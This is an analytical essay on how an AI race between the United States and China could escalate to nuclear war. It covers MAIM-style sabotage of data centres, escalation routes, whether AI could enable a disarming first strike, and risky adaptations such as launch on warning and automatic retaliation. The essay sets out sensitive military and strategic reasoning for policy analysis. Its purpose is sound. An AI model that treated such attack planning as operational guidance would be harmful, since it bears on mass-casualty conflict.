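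Delaney puts high-altitude nuclear detonation at the top. A nuclear explosion above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a vast area, and a few could set back American AI by years. He thinks the United States probably could not intercept every missile if China launched several. The attacker would not need to know where the data centres were, and might convince itself that the attack was restrained because it caused no blast on the ground. The victim would lose power for hospitals and water supplies as well as for computers. It might also fear for its military communications and conclude that a disarming strike would follow. Nobody has tested such an attack on a modern power grid, so estimates of the damage and the victim's response are guesses.

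Delaney expects China to start with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would show how seriously it took the matter and leave time for a settlement. This is probably right if superintelligence takes a year or two to arrive. But if Chinese leaders thought they had only a month, they might skip the milder attacks that take longest to work.

### Four routes to nuclear use

#### Sabotage fails

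An attacker whose sabotage fails is worse off than before. The rival is closer to completing its AI, has tightened its security, and knows that somebody is trying to stop it. The attacker therefore has more reason to attack again, and its remaining options are more violent.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept part of this. They write that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its best models. They also say that if a rival hardens its project and ignores demands for negotiation, other states will have ample confirmation that its intentions are belligerent. But a purely defensive government would also harden its data centres after an attack, so the attacker could mistake a response to its own sabotage for proof of belligerence.

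An early attack that fails could still end the conflict. A leader who had believed that hackers could stop the programme might decide that it can't be stopped and settle for a deal, though that depends largely on whether the rival offers one at that moment. Delaney thinks China would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown, since a government worried enough to attack should also be willing to hold back.

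#### The leading state retaliates

Nuclear war could also begin with the victim's response. Delaney lists several reasons why American leaders might not back down. They might assume China was bluffing, because it has issued many "final warnings" that led to little action. They might accept that a settlement was in the country's interest but fear looking weak. Some might think a decisive advantage was worth a war.

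Katzke and Futerman explain why an attacker might take the risk anyway. Full-scale American nuclear retaliation would be about as bad for China or Russia as an American superintelligence. But both sides would want to avoid nuclear war, so such retaliation would not be certain, and an attacker might think it could keep the war limited, even if it used tactical nuclear weapons.

This reasoning is dangerous because the victim can use it too. If China expects the United States to hold back for fear of nuclear war, the United States can expect the same of China and feel free to hit back hard. Each government would think its next step was safe because it assumed the other would stop. Even if both sincerely wanted a limited war, they could disagree about its limits. The United States might regard a strike on Chinese missile bases as a proportionate response to missile strikes on Virginia, while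 China might see it as the start of an attempt to disarm it.

A public American promise of severe retaliation might prevent the first attack. Delaney mentions it as an option for those who want the United States to keep racing. The promise would also make it harder for a president to ignore an attack that happened anyway.

#### A conventional missile looks nuclear

Delaney raises a more technical problem with missile strikes. China's DF-41 and DF-5B missiles can reach American data centres, but China seemingly has no way to use them so that the United States would know they carried no nuclear warheads. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and during that time American leaders would see what might be a nuclear attack and have to decide whether to wait before responding.

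The size of the attack would affect how the United States interpreted it. The United States could wait for two or three missiles to land before responding, because so few could not destroy its nuclear forces, whatever warheads they carried. A hundred missiles would do far more damage to the AI industry but would also look much more like a disarming strike. An attacker that wanted to appear restrained would therefore have to fire too few missiles to be sure of success. It could announce its targets in advance, but the United States would have little reason to believe the announcement.

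Chinese planners presumably understand this, and Delaney thinks it would make them especially reluctant to use such missiles. The problem therefore makes a strike less likely, but more dangerous if it happens. It also leaves China with few forceful options between sabotage and nuclear use, at least until it has long-range weapons that the United States can recognise as conventional.

#### A Taiwan war spreads to AI

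The analysis so far assumes that a country at peace attacks another over AI. Delaney notes in passing that attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan. This may be the most plausible of the four routes, because no country would have to start a war between nuclear powers over a technology whose effects are still speculative.

In such a war China would have ordinary military reasons to attack data centres, especially if American forces used AI to plan operations or find targets. The long-term fear of superintelligence would be another reason, perhaps a decisive one if the war seemed likely to speed up American AI research. The United States could reason the same way about China. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced chips, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe the AI hardware supply chain as so fragile that a powerful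 state could block it for months or years. Fear of falling behind in AI could therefore conceivably be one reason for a war over the island.

An escalation ladder would be little help once the two countries were at war. A cyberattack on a laboratory could serve as a warning about AI in peacetime, but during a war it would be one attack among many. Both countries would also have their nuclear forces on alert and would be more inclined to assume the worst about a missile launch.

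### The dispute over whether sabotage can deter

#### Where are the red lines?

Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear attack, so a country could advance towards superintelligence in small steps, none of which looks worth a war. They call this the "salami slicing problem". They also doubt that governments will regard a large training run as an act of war, because most people see it as legitimate business and see a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage.

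Hendrycks and Khoja answer that there is a usable red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which a large fleet of AI systems builds the next generation without human researchers. They add that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. They also argue that views about what is legitimate can change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

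The cyber example is of limited help here. Everybody already knows that they are not supposed to black out another country's cities, so the only unclear point is how much damage is too much. AI companies have no such understanding about automated research, and they move towards it gradually, as AI goes from assisting researchers to replacing them. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), a set of American policy proposals, calls for specified thresholds at which automated research would be likely to pose severe risks. The thresholds are meant to help decide when governments should slow the industry down, but publishing them would also give foreign governments something to watch for. Those governments would still need to find out whether a laboratory had crossed one.

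#### Can a rival see what is happening?

Wildeford and Delaney think it may be possible to hide data centres or spread training over many sites, which would make a rival's AI even harder to assess. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, consider this a reason not to adopt MAIM at all. They warn that if each side had to watch the other for an ambiguous moment of danger, the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

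Faster AI progress would make this worse. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja, who report his objection, reply that most projections are for months to years. They add that if the warning time is that short, inspections and other transparency measures could let states enforce an earlier red line with a wider margin of safety.

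They also reply, more generally, that poor visibility is a problem in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This is a fair point if states would attack each other's projects anyway, since agreed rules could then prevent some mistakes, but it is much weaker if they would not. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts do not currently see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching, and that American leaders expect to stay ahead. If so, telling both governments that a sensible state sabotages its rival's AI could create a danger that did not exist before.

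#### Would sabotage work?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that cyberattacks alone would stop a determined programme, which could move its training elsewhere. But Hendrycks and Khoja think today's projects are very vulnerable. In 2025 they described security at most laboratories as remarkably lax, and the data centres as too large and hot to put underground easily. Protecting them would take so long that a country would lose some of its lead.

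Rehman and colleagues raise an objection that holds even if sabotage works perfectly. A country that gives in to the threat loses its programme anyway, so it may as well ignore the threat and take the chance that the attack will fail. Abecassis similarly argues that sabotage would not hurt a dedicated rival enough to deter it.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without stopping every race. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods could steer a rival towards safer ones, and the rival would have to divert money from research to protection. They also doubt that any state would continue regardless of the consequences once it understood how strongly others would react.

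If sabotage would leave a state no worse off than surrender, the threat of sabotage has to deter mainly through fear of what comes afterwards. MAIM would then depend on the same risk of war that it is supposed to control. The solution is to make surrender less damaging. If China agreed to slow down too, the United States would give up superintelligence for the time being but keep its other AI systems and its security, which is much better than losing its data centres. The threat is more likely to work when it comes with such an offer.

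#### Are there too many targets?

Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He concludes that the threat behind MAIM is not credible. If his claim is true, it also eliminates most of the steps between sabotage and nuclear use.

Hendrycks and Khoja would dispute the number of targets. They point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large data centres, and that an attacker could also block the supply of chips. Delaney likewise describes computing power as highly centralised for now. Both sides may be right, because the number of targets depends on the attacker's goal. Interrupting one dangerous training run might require hitting only a few places, but ending a country's capacity to build superintelligence would require hitting a great many repeatedly.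 A limited attack could realistically aim for a six-month delay, but this would solve the attacker's problem only if the two countries used the time to reach an agreement.

Mazarr cites the lack of conventional options as a reason no attack would come. Most leaders would stop if the next step were nuclear. But if a cyberattack failed, a leader who was certain of disempowerment would have no way to end the danger short of a nuclear attack.

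The critics show that MAIM is unlikely to produce a stable peace, since sabotage may be ineffective and governments may misjudge when to use it, but governments may still try it. A leader who overestimates what sabotage can do is more likely to try it, and will then have to decide what to do when it fails.

### Proposals to stop the climb

#### Keeping AI projects open to attack

Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep the mild forms of attack available and make them less likely to cause a wider war. One of their proposals is to build data centres far from cities and important military sites. An attack would then kill fewer people, and the victim would have less reason to think it was the start of a larger attack. Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should favour stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see more of the project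 and could disrupt it with hackers instead of missiles.

Remote sites seem worth having if a country is building new data centres anyway. Leaders would find it easier to order an attack that would kill few people, but fewer deaths would also make it easier for the victim to limit its response. Deliberately weak cybersecurity is much harder to justify. Criminals and terrorists could exploit the same weaknesses, and a rival that used them to steal the AI might no longer fear falling behind but would then have the dangerous system too.

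With an agreed escalation ladder, each government would know how the other was likely to interpret its actions. The United States and China might agree, for instance, to treat interference with a training run as a protest about AI rather than the start of a war. It is hard to imagine an American president saying publicly that China is allowed to sabotage American companies within limits. A private understanding is more plausible, though it might not survive a change of government or an attack that did more damage than intended.

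Transparency is the most useful of these proposals because it could prevent attacks based on mistakes. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest verifying where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. They argue that rivals would accept limits on AI only if they could detect and stop violations, so the threat of sabotage could lead to an enforceable treaty. But inspections that confirmed superintelligence was near would not calm a rival, and any inspection would give the rival a more accurate list of targets.

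#### Riding out the race

As an alternative, Frelinger and Mueller of RAND propose making attacks less useful. Their AGI Rideout strategy calls for a tougher AI industry and defences against an adversary's AI. They base it on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and do not intend it to win the race or slow it down.

Mazarr similarly proposes hidden and dispersed facilities, active defences and spare capacity. He would add formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress. He also wants a country to be able to retaliate in many ways, so that nobody could expect to get away with an attack that superintelligence made possible.

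Some of this has support for reasons unrelated to MAIM. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) recommends that the United States designate AI data centres as critical infrastructure, set federal standards for their physical and cyber security, and build more of them for redundancy. Governments might well harden the industry just to make it reliable.

The Cold War comparison supports only half of the Rideout strategy, learning to withstand an adversary's AI. This is much like having a missile submarine that nobody can find, because a country that expects to survive falling behind in AI has less reason to attack the leader. The comparison does not support the other half, protecting the country's own AI project. A hidden submarine reassures both sides because it is useful for retaliation and does not grow more powerful while it hides, but an AI project that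 nobody can damage may keep improving until it threatens the rival's submarines. Protecting the project therefore protects what the rival fears.

*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned blog assessment of the Rideout paper, argues that China might take American hardening as preparation for a breakout, and that if AI could improve itself fast enough, riding out the transition might only postpone a country's defeat. The blog is a weak authority, but both criticisms are reasonable. The strategy works best if AI progress is gradual, as Mazarr expects, and in that case the danger of war is already smaller.

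#### When hardening helps

Whether hardening an AI project makes nuclear war more or less likely depends on which attacks it prevents and on how desperate the attacker is. A simple example shows this. Suppose that a government carries out an attack whenever

*s* > *k* × *w*,

where *s* is the chance that the attack stops the rival's programme, *w* is the chance that it leads to all-out nuclear war, and *k* is how many times worse the government thinks such a war would be than disempowerment. It starts with the mildest attack that passes this test and moves up if that fails.

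All the numbers here are invented. Sabotage has a 2% chance of leading to all-out nuclear war, a conventional missile strike 10% and a limited nuclear strike 60%. Sabotage stops an unprotected programme 50% of the time and a protected one 5% of the time. Missiles stop an unprotected programme 70% of the time and a protected one 30% of the time. A limited nuclear strike stops the programme 90% of the time, whatever the builder does. The table gives the resulting chance of all-out nuclear war.

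| What the builder protects against | Attacker thinks nuclear war is five times as bad as disempowerment | Attacker thinks they are equally bad |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% | 15% |
| Sabotage only | 10% | 26% |
| Missiles only | 2% | 25% |
| Sabotage and missiles | 0% | 47% |

Thorough protection can stop an attacker that fears nuclear war much more than disempowerment, because no attack is then worth the risk. Protecting only against sabotage makes matters worse, because the attacker loses the milder option but still finds missiles worth firing, so it goes straight to them. Protecting only against missiles is much better, since the attacker can try sabotage but has no reason to escalate when it fails.

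The last column shows the case that Hendrycks and Khoja have reason to worry about. An attacker that considers disempowerment as bad as nuclear war will keep escalating, and every kind of protection makes it more likely to end up using nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman come close to describing such a government when they write that full-scale American retaliation and an American superintelligence would pose similar threats to a rival. Most governments would probably consider nuclear war considerably worse than disempowerment, because it would end their rule and also kill much of their population, but rulers who expected to lose their own lives along with their power might not.

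Some ways of protecting an AI project from one kind of attack expose it to another. Strict secrecy is easiest to enforce at a few closely guarded sites, but Katzke and Futerman point out that such centralisation would make the project more vulnerable to a single military attack. This arrangement, shown in the second row of the table, is the worst choice against a cautious attacker. Dispersing the project, as in the third row, creates too many targets for conventional missiles, but a high-altitude nuclear explosion could still damage all of them at once.

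Hardening data centres takes years, and a rival that saw it happening during a tense race would know that it was losing its chance to sabotage them. It might therefore attack early, before it was sure that the AI was dangerous. A country that wants hardened data centres would do better to build them while its rivals still doubt that superintelligence is coming, and to prioritise protection against missiles over the secrecy that would keep inspectors out.

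## Technical assessment: whether advanced AI could disarm a nuclear state

How desperate a government becomes over a rival's AI depends largely on whether it expects its nuclear deterrent to keep working. If no AI can defeat that deterrent, the government has much less reason to start a war now.

A mistaken belief that a rival will be able to disarm a nuclear state could be as dangerous as the real capability, because a state that expected to be disarmed in three years might attack this year. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that the impression of such a capability alone might undermine mutual assured destruction. The technology theorist Eric Drexler argues in *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that a side that thinks it is losing, rightly or wrongly, could turn to extreme responses, possibly including nuclear ones.

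Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, gave a detailed sceptical assessment in a March 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. They list three ways to defeat a second strike: destroy the weapons, disable the communications that control them, or shoot down the missiles the victim fires in return.

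### Finding and destroying the weapons

#### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies search for them mainly by sound, which the ocean distorts and background noise masks. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

AI might help find submarines by combining faint signals from many sources. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention sonar, detectors that sense how a steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field, and satellite radar that might pick up a submarine's wake. Underwater drones could patrol between the fixed sensors. But a navy could jam the sensors, play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its boats near home, where it can protect them. James Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, reports a colleague's suggestion that if submarines became easy to find in the oceans,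 the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into large lakes such as Lake Superior and Lake Baikal.

Covering the oceans might take millions of sensors, some of them in waters where the target's navy could sabotage them. Other states would probably notice such a project and have years to respond. It is more worrying that an AI might learn to extract more from data the United States already collects, because other states might not notice.

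The US Navy's tracking of Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s is a partial precedent. The Navy was quite good at tracking them, as they were noisy and had to pass through a narrow gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, but it could never find all of them at once. Finding nearly all would not have been enough, since a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on AI and deterrence, adds that an attacker might have to use nuclear warheads on large areas of ocean to be sure of destroying a submarine. China has too few warheads to do this easily.

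#### Mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks that move between hiding places. AI is better suited to finding these launchers than to finding submarines. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and China has paraded its launchers through Beijing, so an AI system would have plenty of pictures to learn from. Narrowing down a launcher's location would help even without finding its exact position, because in most public studies the attacker bombards the whole area where the launcher might be, and a smaller area takes fewer warheads.

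Many countermeasures are cheap. The defender can hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks or make the real ones drive faster. In a crisis it could also shoot down satellites to create gaps in coverage, though its rival might take that as the start of a war. Better image analysis could arrive within months, but watching every road continuously would require many more satellites.

#### Silos and surprise

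An attacker already knows where a state's missile silos are, but the state can still save its missiles by firing them before the incoming warheads land, a policy called launch on warning. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Govind Pimpale argues that a surprise attack could be too fast for this policy to work. Missiles from submarines near the coast, or weapons already in orbit, could reach inland targets in under 10 minutes. He thinks leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and order a response.

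Pimpale also points out that in peacetime most bombers, mobile launchers and submarines are at known bases, so an attacker that kept its preparations secret would have to search only for the few submarines at sea. This is a good argument against assuming that the attacker must hunt for every weapon, but it depends on complete surprise. A government that feared a superintelligent rival would probably have already sent more submarines to sea and moved its mobile launchers out of their bases.

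### Cutting off the order to retaliate

An attacker that could not find every weapon might try to stop anyone from firing the rest. Hacking is the most plausible way for AI to help, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider it the hardest to assess. Hacking needs little new hardware, so a lead in AI could threaten command networks before it threatened submarines.

American nuclear command relies on more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars, command centres and communications links. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground and could survive a direct nuclear hit. AI would be little help against them, because the difficulty is destroying them rather than finding them. Hackers would need continuing access to secret networks, and the defender might discover the intrusion and assume that an attack was coming. The hackers could also rehearse only on a model of the network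 built from incomplete knowledge.

Goldstein and Salib (2025) note in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that nuclear weapons themselves are not connected to any network. Fearon expects threatened states to isolate their command systems more thoroughly and to protect radio messages with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. He concedes that these precautions would fail against an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge, but doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems in a world with such an AI.

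Even a successful attack on communications would probably only delay retaliation, although the attacker could use the delay to hunt for the remaining weapons. Some forces may not need a new order. British missile submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Dead Hand system was designed to trigger retaliation automatically if the leadership was gone.

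### Shooting down the missiles that survive

To stop a large retaliatory attack, a defence must track perhaps hundreds of missiles travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them in less than half an hour. It must also tell warheads from decoys, which cost much less than interceptors. AI could predict trajectories, pick out real warheads and help design cheaper interceptors. Rivals could change how their missiles behave in tests so that the AI learns the wrong signs.

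Cost is the largest obstacle. Winter-Levy and Lalwani cite a possible price of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. The cost is high partly because satellites keep moving, which leaves most interceptors in orbit on the wrong side of the planet at any given moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* therefore estimates that reliably destroying one North Korean Hwasong-18 would take more than 1,600 interceptors.

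Pimpale thinks AI could make hardware so cheap that a superpower could afford about 100,000 interceptors in space. If stopping each missile takes 1,600 interceptors, as estimated, they could stop roughly 60 Hwasong-18s launched together from one place, or fewer faster missiles. This would be nowhere near enough against an intact Russian arsenal, but it could be very useful against the missiles that survived a first strike.

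A missile defence would take time to deploy. The US government estimated that Golden Dome, its planned national missile defence, would take three years, which *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers generous. Rivals would see the launches and could build more warheads, or use weapons that avoid the defence altogether, such as Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing. Fearon suggests that a desperate state might also smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities. Ukraine has shown that smuggling can work for other weapons by secretly moving drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

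### How many weapons would survive

Suppose a country has 300 nuclear weapons, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, 300 × 0.01 = 3 weapons survive. The chance that none survives is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. For a 95% chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs a success rate of about 99.98% per weapon, or about one miss in 5,800.

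In reality, the outcomes would be linked. If the attacker misses a submarine, all its missiles survive, and a decoy that fools the attacker's AI once may fool it everywhere. The table uses invented numbers to show how much this matters.

| How 300 weapons survive or perish | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives | Survivors if the attack falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, with a 0.99 chance of destroying each | 3 | 5% | Usually 1 to 6 |
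| In 15 groups of 20, with a 0.99 chance for each group | 3 | 86% | Usually 20 |
| All together, with a 0.99 chance for the whole arsenal | 3 | 99% | 300 |
| 240 at fixed sites (0.9999 each) and 60 on three submarines (0.99 per submarine) | 0.6 | 95% | Usually 1 or 20 |

The average is the same in the first three rows, but closer links between the outcomes make complete success more likely and failure worse. An argument against a disarming strike that relies only on the first row is therefore too simple. The last row resembles Pimpale's surprise attack, in which the attacker has few separate targets to find. But the attack needs extraordinary reliability against the fixed sites. If the chance of destroying each weapon there were 0.999 instead of 0.9999, the chance of complete success would drop to 76%.

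The attacker would not know which row described its situation. It could test a missile many times, but never an attack on every submarine, launcher and silo at once. If there were a 10% chance that the defender had a trick the AI had missed, the attacker could not be more than 90% confident of success, however good its missiles were. This supports Fearon's doubt that even AGI could reliably estimate the odds of success for an operation with thousands of uncertain steps.

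Missile defence could substantially improve the attacker's odds if only a few weapons were launched in return. According to Pimpale, the United States now has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. Firing five at every incoming weapon would stop about 98% of them if the misses were independent, but the interceptors would run out after eight or nine targets. They would be of little use against 300 weapons, but in the first row of the table they would raise the chance that nothing gets through from 5% to about 95%. This assumes one warhead per missile and no decoys, so the real figure would be much lower. A surviving submarine could also launch more warheads at once than the system could handle.

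#### What chance would a leader accept?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much a successful first strike must be worth before a leader would attempt it:

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*,

where *π* is the chance that the strike succeeds, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* is a fixed cost of attacking. Leaving out the fixed cost, a leader with a 5% chance of success would have to value success at 19 times the damage. With a 95% chance, one-nineteenth would be enough. A leader who regarded the damage as the end of the country might refuse even then.

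The formula assumes that waiting is safe. Suppose a leader sees a 30% chance that the enemy is about to strike, and expects that strike to do as much damage as retaliation for a failed first strike. A first strike with a 70% chance of success is then no riskier than waiting, even if it offers no other benefit. A disarming capability too unreliable to tempt anyone in peacetime could therefore be very dangerous in a crisis.

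Analysts also disagree about how many surviving warheads would make an attack pointless. According to a summary of the Winter-Levy and Lalwani interview, the stakes stay the same even if a strike is 95% effective. Based on estimated stockpiles, the remaining 5% would be about 31 warheads for China and 220 for Russia. But Winter-Levy describes another view, long held by the US government, that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty and that reducing the damage is worthwhile. A government that takes this view may build forces that frighten its rival even though they could never disarm it.

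### What a large lead in AI would change

Some writers expect superintelligence to overcome all these obstacles. Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that it could find an enemy's weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him calling the resulting military advantage "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". It also quotes Hendrycks and colleagues comparing a state with a monopoly on superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

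Fearon objects that if people may imagine any power that physics allows, they will find countless threats and no defence. He would rather ask what a superintelligence could not do. It could not predict a general's coin toss, for example, so a defender could hide its weapons by moving them at random. RAND's Edward Geist goes further, arguing that finding such weapons may be computationally intractable for any machine. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Goldstein and Salib think the most common mistake is to underrate how much AI could change, and the second most common is to imagine AI that can do anything.

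Pimpale's argument is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require superintelligence. His scenario is set in the mid-2030s, when AI systems do most programming and routine office work. The surveillance satellites, interceptors and precise warheads in his plan all rely on known technology that is now too expensive or too slow to build in the necessary numbers. AI would do much of the design work and lower the price. He estimates that a country with a large enough lead could be ready to disarm a rival in two to five years, and thinks only the United States or China could try it.

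He also recognises that once AI does the thinking quickly, progress depends on how fast people can run experiments, and nobody can run a disarming strike as an experiment. Armed forces would also have to absorb the new equipment, which The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* says takes years rather than months. An AI might shorten this by doing more of the work itself, but its owners would then be trusting a system they barely understood with their country's survival.

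The outcome depends on whether the attacker can build its new weapons faster than the defender can respond. Major changes to nuclear forces currently take years. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that the first American Columbia-class submarine, begun in 2020, is due for completion in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads usually take a decade. A state that relied on programmes this slow could not keep up with the attacker in Pimpale's scenario.

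But the defender has quicker options, such as netting, decoys, tunnels and more frequent submarine patrols. These don't require the best AI, and they only need to create enough doubt to deter an attack. This is the main reason to think a deterrent would survive gradual progress. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a fast intelligence explosion could create dangerous periods before the defender had adapted, though they expect political caution and slow institutions to remain obstacles. They also point out that when the United States alone had nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union.

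The answer also differs between countries. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States probably could not disarm China, which has its own AI industry and could keep improving its deterrent. The essay is more pessimistic about Russia, which has a much larger arsenal but could not use the time this provides to build comparable AI. The smaller nuclear powers would be easier still to disarm. On this view, a deterrent mainly gives a state time to develop its own AI, so states with the weakest AI industries are the most vulnerable.

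AI therefore seems unlikely to let a state reliably disarm a nuclear rival unless that state gains a large lead very quickly. But the rival's leaders could not wait for proof. They would see new satellites and interceptors, and hear confident claims about AI, long before anyone knew whether a disarming strike would work.

### How threatened states would adapt

States would try to protect their deterrents long before they lost them. Goldstein and Salib expect them to harden their arsenals first and take extreme measures if that seemed insufficient. The safest improvements, such as new submarines, are among the slowest, so a frightened government might turn to changes it could make within days by issuing new orders.

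#### Launch on warning

A government that doubts its missiles would survive an attack can plan to fire them as soon as satellites and radar indicate one. This protects missiles in silos without new construction. But it gives leaders only minutes to decide whether the warning is real, and warning systems have produced several false alarms. Leaders who believed a rival's AI could disarm them would find a sudden attack more plausible, and so be more likely to act on a false alarm.

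If Pimpale is right about flight times, launch on warning might not work, because the warheads would arrive before leaders finished assessing the threat. The government would then be tempted to remove its leaders from the decision to launch.

#### Delegated launch authority

As far as the public knows, only the president can order an American nuclear launch. Goldstein and Salib suggest that if AI-guided drones could assassinate a president, the United States might give that authority to more people. Killing the leadership would then no longer prevent retaliation, so an enemy would have less to gain from trying.

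The drawback is that more people could start a nuclear war, some of whom would know little about what was happening elsewhere. In a crisis, a submarine commander who lost contact with headquarters might have to decide whether a cyberattack had cut the link or a nuclear attack had destroyed the capital. Winter-Levy adds that states might communicate less with their forces to keep rivals from intercepting messages, which would make silence even harder for a commander to interpret.

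#### Automatic retaliation

A government could also build a system that retaliates without waiting for anyone's decision. Two American analysts, Lowther and McGiffin, argued in 2019 that the United States might need one based on AI. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) weighs their proposal against the dangers. It also describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. VRYAN contributed to the scare of 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to a NATO exercise. The program did not launch any weapons, but it shows how a machine can strengthen a fear that its users already have.

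Goldstein and Salib describe an automatic nuclear launch system that would fire unless its owners regularly sent it coded messages not to. This would make killing the leadership pointless, but a broken transmitter could start a war, as could a rival's hackers if they blocked the messages without knowing their purpose. The state would have to reveal at least part of the system for it to deter rivals.

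They also imagine a weaker state that hides a large nuclear stockpile in a remote place and threatens to detonate it there, with climatic effects that would harm everyone. Missile defence would be useless against this threat, because the weapons would never leave the country. But the threat would be hard to believe, since carrying it out would kill the state's own people. An automatic trigger would make the threat more believable, but would also make the weapons more likely to go off by mistake.

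A government under this kind of pressure may break a promise to keep humans in control of its nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that states have not agreed on what human control means or how to enforce it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that beliefs about technological progress affect the risks countries will take with AI in their nuclear forces. A government that trusts its submarines to survive an attack has little reason to automate those forces. Reassuring a rival that its deterrent is secure, or even letting it build more decoys without protest, could therefore make everyone safer.

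### Dominance without disarmament

A state could fall under a rival's control while its nuclear weapons still worked. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how a country with a huge lead in AI might slowly bring this about. The leading country would build far stronger conventional forces, then make one demand at a time, each too small to be worth a nuclear war. It would use deniable cyberattacks to hold back its rival's industry and research. It would also use skilful propaganda to persuade the rival's elite that resistance was hopeless, although the rival's own AI might help its leaders see through the propaganda.

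Nuclear weapons have never completely prevented losses outside a state's vital interests. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States would not risk its own cities to defend it. They expect a state with AGI to win many more wars of this kind. If China won the AI race, the United States might be unable to resist it in the South China Sea but could still deter an invasion of American territory. Fearon similarly thinks AI could help a state seize territory that a nuclear-armed opponent did not regard as vital.

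A nuclear deterrent works much better when the state's survival is at stake, as in Fearon's example of North Korea. Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic resources but little ability to force its government to do anything it strongly opposes. Sanctions and cyberattacks have a poor record against nuclear states. This is strong evidence that a much richer rival cannot simply dictate terms, even if AI widens the gap.

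North Korea's example is only partly reassuring. Its rulers have kept power and territory, but the country remains poor and depends heavily on trade with China. A great power that expected to end up in that position might consider itself disempowered. The Soviet Union is a more troubling precedent for Russian leaders. The cost of the arms race contributed to its collapse, which happened while it still had thousands of working nuclear weapons. There was no invader to threaten and no moment when using them would have helped.

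A nuclear deterrent therefore protects a state much better against conquest than against gradual decline. But the stronger state cannot be sure which demand its rival will treat as a threat to survival, since that depends partly on domestic politics and personal pride. The weaker state, having lost its other means of influence, would have reason to make nuclear threats earlier and over smaller matters. Russia could find itself in that position even if its submarines all remained undetectable.

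## History: how states have acted when a rival was about to gain power

No government has yet faced a rival on the verge of superintelligence, but many have watched a rival get close to building nuclear weapons. Most did nothing violent. A few bombed the rival's reactors, and several planned to attack but changed their minds.

### Attacks on states without nuclear weapons

The largest body of evidence concerns attacks on the nuclear facilities of states that had no nuclear weapons. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected all the cases they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked such facilities or seriously considered it. Their statistical tests found that past violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the state with the programme, and divergent foreign policy interests all made this more likely.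 Fox and colleagues reran the original data and code in 2020 and got the same estimate for the effect of past conflict, so a calculation error is unlikely. But any list of attacks that governments "seriously considered" still depends on which secret papers they have released.

Attacks on nuclear facilities are rare, and most have happened during wars. There were 16 between 1942 and 2007, including Allied raids on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway, strikes by Iran and Iraq on each other's reactors, and the American bombing of Iraq in 1991. In a 2012 summary of their work, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes, both by Israel. They presumably treated American missile attacks on Iraqi sites in 1993 and 1998 as part of an unfinished war.

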